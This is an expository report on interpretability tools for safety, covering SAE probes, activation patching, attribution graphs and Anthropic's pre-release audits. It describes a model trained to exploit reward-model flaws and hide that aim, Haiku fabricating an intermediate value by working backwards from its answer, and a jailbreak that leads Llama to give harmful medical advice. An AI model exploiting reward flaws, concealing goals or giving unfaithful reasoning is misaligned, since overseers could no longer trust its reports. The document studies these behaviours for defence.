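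A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature fitted even the training data well. Detectors that combined about 20 features did fit it, but they lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the plain probe did. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. The test was probably too easy to show any advantage for SAEs, since a plain probe already scored 0.999. Harder tests exist, such as the disguised attacks that Google later tried on its misuse probes.

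Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoided that problem by using 113 datasets, many of them hard for any probe. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines, judging grammar and recognising text written by ChatGPT. They tested whether a practitioner who trains several kinds of detector and keeps whichever scores best on validation data would get better results by adding SAE probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

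How often SAE probes beat plain probes depends on how strong the plain probes are. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE features, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the SAE win rate rose to 19.6% against plain probes that still used only the last token. When the plain probes also had a good way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

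An SAE feature can generalise badly even when its label is right. For example, a feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature responded mainly to the English words.

SAE features did help in Goodfire's work for Rakuten, but that is a single task and doesn't outweigh the results on 113 datasets. It does suggest that SAE features are worth trying when the training data are synthetic and the real data look different. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant.

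After these results, Google DeepMind's team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it later released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use. If someone can name and label a property, a developer has little reason to pay for an SAE to detect it.

### Problems that nobody has named

The main argument for SAEs is that they can reveal problems no one has identified. Smith and colleagues still recommend them for investigating puzzling behaviour. While looking for features that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in their own project, they found one that responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by checking for question marks. They fixed the data before training the final detectors, so the plain probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

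Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws and then checked whether they had needed an SAE to find them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the best SAE feature responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The plain probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it revealed the same flaw. Smith and colleagues accept that they could probably have found their own flaw without an SAE, given more time.

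These cases only partly test the argument. In each, the researchers had two labelled sets of texts and wanted to know what distinguished them, which a plain probe can help answer. A developer looking for an unknown fault in a new model may have no labelled texts to train a probe on. The evidence for SAEs in that situation comes mainly from investigations of particular models, including Anthropic's audits before release.

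Finding the features related to a topic in a dictionary also takes work. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can search for them, but it needs groups of prompts to compare, and it returns many false positives. For Hebrew and Arabic, it proposed 3,394 features, and a language model that screened them kept six. For harmful content, it ended up with four features across three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Such a search takes little compute. Running the large dictionary on every layer of Gemma 3 27B over a test set of ten million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, as much as serving 32 million tokens. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in data by running it through a smaller model that already has an SAE, such as Gemma 2, so the developer may not need one for its own model.

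### Computing only the features in use

*GateWatch*, published in November 2026, builds detectors from a handful of SAE features and computes only those, starting from the low-compute row of the cost table. It turns each feature into a yes-or-no value, such as whether the feature was active on the last token, on any token or on at least two. It ranks these values by how much more often they are "yes" in one class than in the other, then searches for a short logical rule that combines the best of them, such as "(A or B) and not C".

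The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 9B with 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. With rules of at most five logical operations, the detectors used 3.8 features on average. Computing those features takes about 27,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 117 million for a full encoder with 16,384 features.

| Detector | What it could read | Mean accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five plain probes | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% | 987 kilobytes |
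| Probe on all 16,384 SAE features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% | 115 megabytes |
| *GateWatch*, up to five operations | All layers and tokens | 80.49% | 26 kilobytes |
| *GateWatch*, up to five operations | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% | not reported |

The detector can discard nearly the whole encoder and lose about one percentage point, but only if it can choose features from anywhere in the model. When limited to the same access as the other probes, it was 7.64 points behind the full SAE probe. The study does not report how a plain probe would do with access to all layers and tokens, which is needed for a fair comparison.

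The result also varied by type of task. The short rules beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend on what a text mentions, such as spotting spam, but trailed it by 5.58 points on 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Misuse monitoring involves both kinds of task, since attackers and defenders often mention the same things.

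With 1,000 *GateWatch* monitors reading every layer and token on one A100 chip, the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Throughput fell to 66–81% with full SAE probes and small neural networks, but only to 95–96% with plain linear probes run through the same system. *GateWatch* therefore reduces the overhead of SAE features to about that of plain probes, and its remaining advantage is a rule that people can read.

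How much they learn from the reading depends on the feature labels. The spam rule uses five features and is right 96.8% of the time. According to the features' automatic descriptions, two respond to insurance promotions and online loans, which makes sense for spam, but another responds to citations and structured content in legal documents. Either that label is wrong or the rule relies on a coincidental pattern in the dataset. An operator who had to explain why the system blocked a customer would need to find out which.

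## Activation patching on Chinchilla and its faster approximations

Probes and SAE features can show that a model represents some information, for instance that a request looks like a test. Showing whether that information affects the answer requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### One pair of prompts

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through an example on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". The output score is the difference between the model's logits for the two names, which are its raw scores before it converts them to probabilities:

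*M* = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

The test then has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record *M*.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token put in the saved clean activation. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record *M* again.

The effect of the chosen site *n* is

effect(*n*) = *M*(corrupted run with the clean activation at *n*) − *M*(corrupted run).

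To compare prompts, researchers often divide the change in *M* by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If *M* is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −3 to 1.5 has closed 4.5/6, or 75%, of the gap. The percentage can mislead, because a patch that only left the model unable to choose between the names would bring *M* to 0 and score 50%. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses this measure along with a second one that guards against the worst damage by counting a changed answer only if the two permitted answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

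Nanda repeated the third run for every layer and token. In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of a name restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

The second and third runs differ only in the patched activation, so any change in the score is an effect of that activation. But patching tests only what differs between the prompts, so we cannot use this pair to learn how the model predicts that a name should come next.

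Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. If two parts of a model carry the same information, either may be enough without the other. Nanda notes that some parts of GPT-2 Small take over when an earlier part is damaged, which can make an important component look irrelevant.

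### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Earlier studies of this kind had used small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the method on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, on six topics where Chinchilla did well. They studied only how the model got from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it knew the answer. Even that takes a large model. On the full benchmark, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about as often as guessing.

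Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 independent attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues patched only 45 of them. To choose these, they calculated how much each component adds directly to the final logits, which takes one forward pass per prompt for all the components together. Averaged over 128 prompts, the 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. They patched the 45 one at a time and then all at once. When they copied all 45 activations from a second question, the model mostly gave the second question's answer letter.

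The tests took little compute. If each of the 45 tests used 128 prompts of 100 tokens, the full set took as much compute as serving 576,000 tokens. Interpreting the results was the hard part. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. A head in layer 24 had a surprisingly large effect because it passes other heads information about the right answer.

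Some of those other heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads track something like "the *n*th item in a list", and built a simplified version that worked as well as the original heads when the answers were labelled A, B, C and D. When they relabelled the answers with random capital letters, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly on those questions. The project took a lot of labour and only partly explained the last step of one narrow skill.

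### Patching studies in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have often used open models smaller than Chinchilla, but they address questions closer to safety. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) patches three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to find which components produce refusals after different kinds of post-training. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for advance planning in rhymes, using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the activation for "bliss" at the end of one line with the one for "joy", the model ended the next line with "toy". Such patches had little effect in the two smallest models but a clear effect in those with 4 billion parameters or more, so results from a small model may not hold for the large one a company will release.

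Anthropic has intervened on its closed Claude models, but mainly on features, for attribution graphs and for audits before release.

### Counting the passes

Each site tested takes one forward pass. In a model with 100 layers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has

100 × 1,000 = 100,000 sites,

and so needs 100,000 passes, which together process 100 million tokens. Layers before the patch and tokens before it do not change, so a careful implementation can reuse them and cut the compute to about a quarter. The count also has to be multiplied by the number of prompt pairs.

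A whole layer is a coarse unit. The table shows how the count changes with smaller units in Chinchilla, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens and without reuse. The figure for neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, comes from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind published before its paper on Gemini's probes.

| Unit patched at each token | Forward passes | Tokens served for the same compute |
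|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 82,000 | 84 million |
| Attention head | 5.2 million | 5.4 billion |
| Neuron | 2.7 billion | 2.7 trillion |

A company that serves a trillion tokens a day could run the computation in the first row on hundreds of prompts before a release. The computation in the last row would use nearly three days of the company's serving compute for a single prompt.

### Estimating every patch at once

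Attribution patching, which Nanda developed while at Anthropic, replaces all those passes with an estimate. Let *a* be the activation at some site in the corrupted run and *a*′ the activation at the same site in the clean run. Write *M*(*a*) for the score as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the corrupted run as it was. The true effect of the patch is *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). If the score changes roughly in a straight line between the two values, then

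*M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*),

where the gradient ∇*M*(*a*) lists how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes. A backward pass, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the gradient at every site at once. One forward pass on each prompt supplies *a*′ and *a*, so two forward passes and one backward pass yield an estimate for every layer, head and neuron at every token.

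A backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes. Nanda estimates a speed-up of 30,000 times for patching the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 tokens. For Chinchilla's neurons, the speed-up would be nearly 700 million times.

The straight line is sometimes a bad approximation. A head sets its attention to a token by passing a score through a curve that flattens at both ends, much like the function σ that turns a probe's logit into a probability. Suppose a patch moves that score from 6 to −6. The attention falls from 99.8% to 0.2%, but the curve is so flat at 6 that the gradient predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important sites for this reason.

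They also found that the approximation can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the 0.9 by 10% shrinks the total to 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

The improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. It recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two forward passes. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In an 80-layer model, the whole procedure takes about as much compute as 166 forward passes, which is about 500 times less than patching every layer at every token of a 1,024-token prompt. Reusing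 intermediate results would roughly halve the compute.

### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects by patching, then counted how many passes each method needed to find and confirm the most important sites. This count measures how well a method ranks sites, not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, and AtP\* found sites that attribution patching had missed. Because both methods can miss important sites, the researchers also patched random groups of the remaining sites to put an upper limit on any effect they had overlooked.

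Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of it to curvature in the network after the patched component, and corrected for it with a second-order term that takes an extra backward pass per component. Splitting the correction into five steps takes about five times as much compute. The table gives the error on four of the combinations; the name task is the one with John and Mary.

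| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the Llama model, the correction works very well on names but hardly at all on facts. In the small Pythia model, a single step doubled the error.

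Single neurons are a much easier case. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. Their method patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of attribution patching estimates, shifts the other estimates by the median error among those 64, and then patches the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates. Error here means the total error divided by the total true effect.

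| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.4–1.8% | 0.3 |
| With 256 real patches | 0.7–1.2% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 53–125 |

On factual questions, attribution patching on the same model had an error of 61% in one study and 1.8% in the other. The studies calculated error differently, and the first patched whole attention heads after swapping a random token into the prompt, which changes the activations more. Nanda had also found the estimate good for head outputs and bad for the residual stream. An error rate from one set-up is a poor guide to another, so anyone relying on the estimates should confirm the largest ones with real patches, which is easy for short prompts. At the speeds in the table, patching every neuron in Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers would take between 40 and 90 minutes per prompt on one GPU.

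Some researchers have gone back to full patching. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with brackets, reports that the faster approximations did not find a set of components that reproduced the model's behaviour.

### What a patching test needs

The prompts have to match closely, preferably token by token. Zhang and Wang could not fully run a task with two-digit numbers on Gemma because its tokenizer splits each number into two tokens. The behaviour also has to be measurable as a number, such as the difference between two logits. Behaviour that spans a long reply takes more compute to score. The experiments in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched three places in every layer, and the model had to write a new reply of up to 4,096 tokens after each patch.

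Patching also requires more access to a model than probing does. A probe only reads activations, whereas patching overwrites them, and attribution patching also needs gradients, which systems built to serve users do not normally compute. Outsiders can overwrite activations and compute gradients on open models, and *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes software for running such experiments remotely on models that someone else hosts. The ordinary interfaces to closed models do not allow either operation.

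These requirements suit a specific question about a finished model. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) illustrates the scale. The researchers varied the stated score penalty for asking for help and patched activations at the token that stated it. They scanned eight layers at three positions on 128 questions, then chose one layer at each of two positions before testing on 512 new questions. The main tests took about 12,000 patched runs per model, plus controls that substituted random changes of the same size.

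A developer could run attribution patching on 1,000 prompt pairs of 1,000 tokens each, and confirm the top 100 sites for every pair, with the compute needed to process 104 million tokens. That is about 0.01% of a day's traffic for a company serving a trillion tokens a day. The developer would still have to write the prompt pairs and work out what the important sites do, and the Chinchilla study suggests that this would take most of the effort.

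Even attribution patching would add about 300% to the compute for reading each prompt in live traffic. It needs one more forward pass, on a matched prompt, and a backward pass that takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A user's message arrives without a matched prompt, and often without two candidate answers to compare. If the system could supply both, it would get a ranking of components, but someone would still have to interpret the ranking before deciding whether to block the reply.

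## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike activation patching, an attribution graph needs only one prompt, and it is made of features, which people can often interpret. Anthropic published its version of the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

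### From a prompt to a graph

Researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for Haiku with up to 30 million features. In the largest, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Errors of that size can build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer research model (not Haiku) with that model's best transcoder, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out the easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident.

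A replacement that disagrees with the original this often would be unreliable, so researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, keeping both at their values from that run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

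Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*, the strength of the connection, or edge, is

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the change in the input to *t* for each unit of *s*. The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" gets 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for capitals and −0.5 from a third. Its input is 3.0, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

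A single backward pass from *t* gives *w* for every earlier feature. Each active feature requires its own pass, so a 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token takes about 2,000 passes.

The result can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, most of them unimportant. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix *A*. The entries of *A*² then give the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, those of *A*³ the strength of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

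*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The attribution graphs are pruned to the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

A researcher then has to read the graph, labeling each remaining feature and grouping features that play the same part in this prompt into "supernodes". For instance, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters is that the word starts with D. The finished graph describes the corrected replacement model, so researchers check it by turning groups of features up or down in the original model.

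### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. A text monitor could not distinguish these, because Haiku writes nothing between the prompt and the answer.

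In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin ones, so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing that group instead made Haiku answer with something other than a capital. For a stricter test, they graphed a prompt about Oakland and found its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

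Another case is closer to what a safety team would look for. Haiku wrote out reasoning that led to a target answer, but the graph showed that it had made up an intermediate value by working backwards from that answer. Someone who read only the reasoning could mistake the value for the result of a calculation.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

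Freezing attention causes many of the failures, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku answers correctly when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A July 2025 follow-up listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains attention patterns through features and adds them to the graphs.

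Error terms also limit the graphs, because they have no inputs and a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. Attackers often disguise requests this way, so a graph may be least informative on the prompts that a misuse team most wants to understand.

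A graph that looks complete can also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They think it could catch some problems by luck, but a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

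### Training, computing and reading

An attribution graph takes resources at three stages: training the transcoder, computing the graph and reading it. The transcoder is trained once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute this training takes for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
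| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the transcoders for Haiku. The largest one had six times as many features as the transcoder for Gemma 2 9B and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, training its transcoder would have taken about 32 times as much compute as Gemma's, or 123,000 H100-hours, and more if Haiku is larger.

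Computing a graph takes far less compute. For a 20-token prompt on Gemma 2 9B, 2,000 backward passes take at most the compute of 4,000 forward passes, about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. An H100 running at the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume for training would take about three seconds. That is still 4,000 times the compute for reading the prompt, which rules out making graphs for all live traffic.

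Attribution graphs are slow to read. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic's public summary of the work gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If unsuccessful graphs take as long to read as successful ones, each useful result takes four to eight hours of reading.

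The table gives rough costs for all three on Gemma 2 9B, assuming $3 per H100-hour, $100 per researcher-hour and 1.5 hours to read each graph. In the last row, a language model replaces the researcher, at 5 to 60 cents per graph.

| Cost | Ten prompts | Ten million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoder | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| Computing the graphs | 2 cents | $24,000 |
| Reading by researchers | $1,500 | $1.5 billion |
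| Reading by a language model | $0.50–6 | $0.5–6 million |

For ten prompts, training is the largest cost, unless someone has already released a suitable transcoder. After about 77 prompts, reading the graphs costs more than training. For ten million prompts, researchers would need about 7,500 working years to read the graphs, and the other costs are small by comparison. Reading is still the largest cost when a language model does it, and would remain so if the graphs took ten times as long to compute as estimated here.

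### Cheaper transcoders, or none

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that makes graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, displays the graphs and lets people annotate them. With these tools, researchers don't have to write their own software, but someone still has to group and interpret the features.

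Training has become easier for outsiders as well. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours, or about $400 at the price above. The transcoder had about a million features and learned from 300 million tokens. Compression cut activation storage from about 20 terabytes to around 4. A university group can manage that, but Llama-3.2-1B is tiny by frontier standards.

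Single-layer transcoders take less compute to train than cross-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but they produce worse graphs. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, features accounted for 61% of the influence from prompt to output with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with single-layer ones. Error terms made up the rest.

It may be possible to build graphs from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neuron graphs perform as well as SAE-based graphs of the same size and reproduce some findings made with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed clearly worse than either kind of transcoder on the measures they used. Their neuron baseline was simple and ignored weakly active neurons, so the newer tracing method may explain part of the disagreement.

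### Automating the grouping

The most direct way to save the researcher's time is to have a language model describe the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts, sort the features into groups and then tidy up the groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph pruned to 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. All the graphs came from Gemma 2 2B.

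The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a group's description and tried to pick the group's true member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from feature descriptions. When the test used example texts instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

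On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the missing state or country 97 times. GPT-5 mini could see the question, so it may have known what to look for. But suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which suggests that the model uses them. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps. People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

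Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by fixed rules instead, so anyone can check which rule put a feature in its group. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and the software records where each feature responds. In the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". In the variations, it also responded to several other small words, always just before "capital", so the rules classed it as promoting "capital". The procedure takes 14–24 minutes per prompt on one small data-centre chip.

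Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping one answer for another, much as Lindsey and colleagues had swapped Texas for California. They tried to redirect 49 other state-capital prompts to Austin, using either their own groups for the Dallas prompt or groups made by hand.

| Features amplified | Prompts redirected to Austin |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
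| Most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

The human groups did about as well with far fewer features, 21 compared with 458 in the full set of automatic groups. The comparison is only partly between human and machine, because the automatic method chose the features to suppress in both cases. The automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states, 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. Random features never succeeded more than 7.6% of the time. Each success is the best result from trying several combinations of groups and searching for the right strength, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

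These tests all use short factual questions with a known chain of reasoning. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and claims to be in a hurry. Their software traced the model's neurons on about 150 variations of this message, sorted the neurons into 20 groups by what activated them and what they promoted, and had language models describe each group. People still chose the number of groups and the set of prompts.

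The model gave harmful advice in 28% of replies to the original message. Suppressing a group that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, so that group was helping to prevent harmful advice. Doubling a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Suppressing a third group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced it to zero. Arora and colleagues think this third group is responsible for following instructions in general, which would make its label misleading. A developer who trusted the label might have switched the group off, expecting a narrow fix.

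### Searching a thousand graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers make graphs first and look for surprises afterwards. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma was completing a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have planned the river's name in advance. In the other, several Academy Award categories competed to complete a sentence.

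Annotating the 1,000 graphs cost about $50, at 5 cents each, and rating them cost extra. A researcher would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read them all, compared with 10 to 20 hours for the final ten. Nobody read the other 990, so the number of interesting graphs the rating missed is unknown. Neither of the two findings was a fault in the model. A developer looking for hidden misbehaviour would need to test the search on models with known faults.

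### Long transcripts

In 2025 Anthropic said that the method would have to improve to handle agents' transcripts, which run to many thousands of words. Computing a full graph soon becomes impractical as prompts get longer, because the compute grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length doubles both the number of active features and the number of tokens that each backward pass covers. At 100 active features per token, a 100,000-token transcript would take as much compute as serving two trillion tokens.

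Researchers don't need the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive version that starts from the output and follows only the most influential features. If it stopped after 2,000 features, tracing the same transcript would take as much compute as serving 400 million tokens. That is 0.04% of a day's traffic for a company that serves a trillion tokens a day, which is practical for a few important cases.

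Deciding what to trace is harder, because each graph explains one output token and an agent may write tens of thousands. An investigator could choose the token where the agent issued a forbidden command, perhaps with help from a probe or text monitor, but the graph might show only the last step of a decision the agent made much earlier. Attention also matters more in a long transcript, because the investigator usually wants to know which earlier passage led to the action and why the model attended to it.

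The automated methods help little here so far. Patel and colleagues tested theirs on passages of one or two sentences, Birardi and Paulo on single sentences, and Arora and colleagues on a message of about 50 words. But attribution graphs have already been used beyond Haiku and small open models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the tools the company tried in its alignment assessment before release. For that kind of investigation, explaining one suspicious decision may be enough, and a few hours of a researcher's time is a reasonable amount to spend on it.

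## Interpretability in Anthropic's pre-release audits of Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card with most new Claude models. The card reports what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, several of these cards have included findings from interpretability tools. Anthropic had already practised this kind of audit on a model it had deliberately made faulty.

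### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise. One group of researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that all 52 flaws were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

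Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied. Three teams found the hidden aim, and the fourth, which didn't have the training data, failed. A small part of that data described the invented flaws, and a team that found this part could read the whole list there or ask the model for it.

The best team found those documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one that responded to the documents. Anthropic then used the same sentence as the query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search worked equally well without using the model's activations.

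SAEs did better than document search when the only clue was an odd answer, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching for documents similar to the recipe just returns more recipes. But SAE features for reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote it, and by switching them on and off, the researchers confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate, which a search cannot show.

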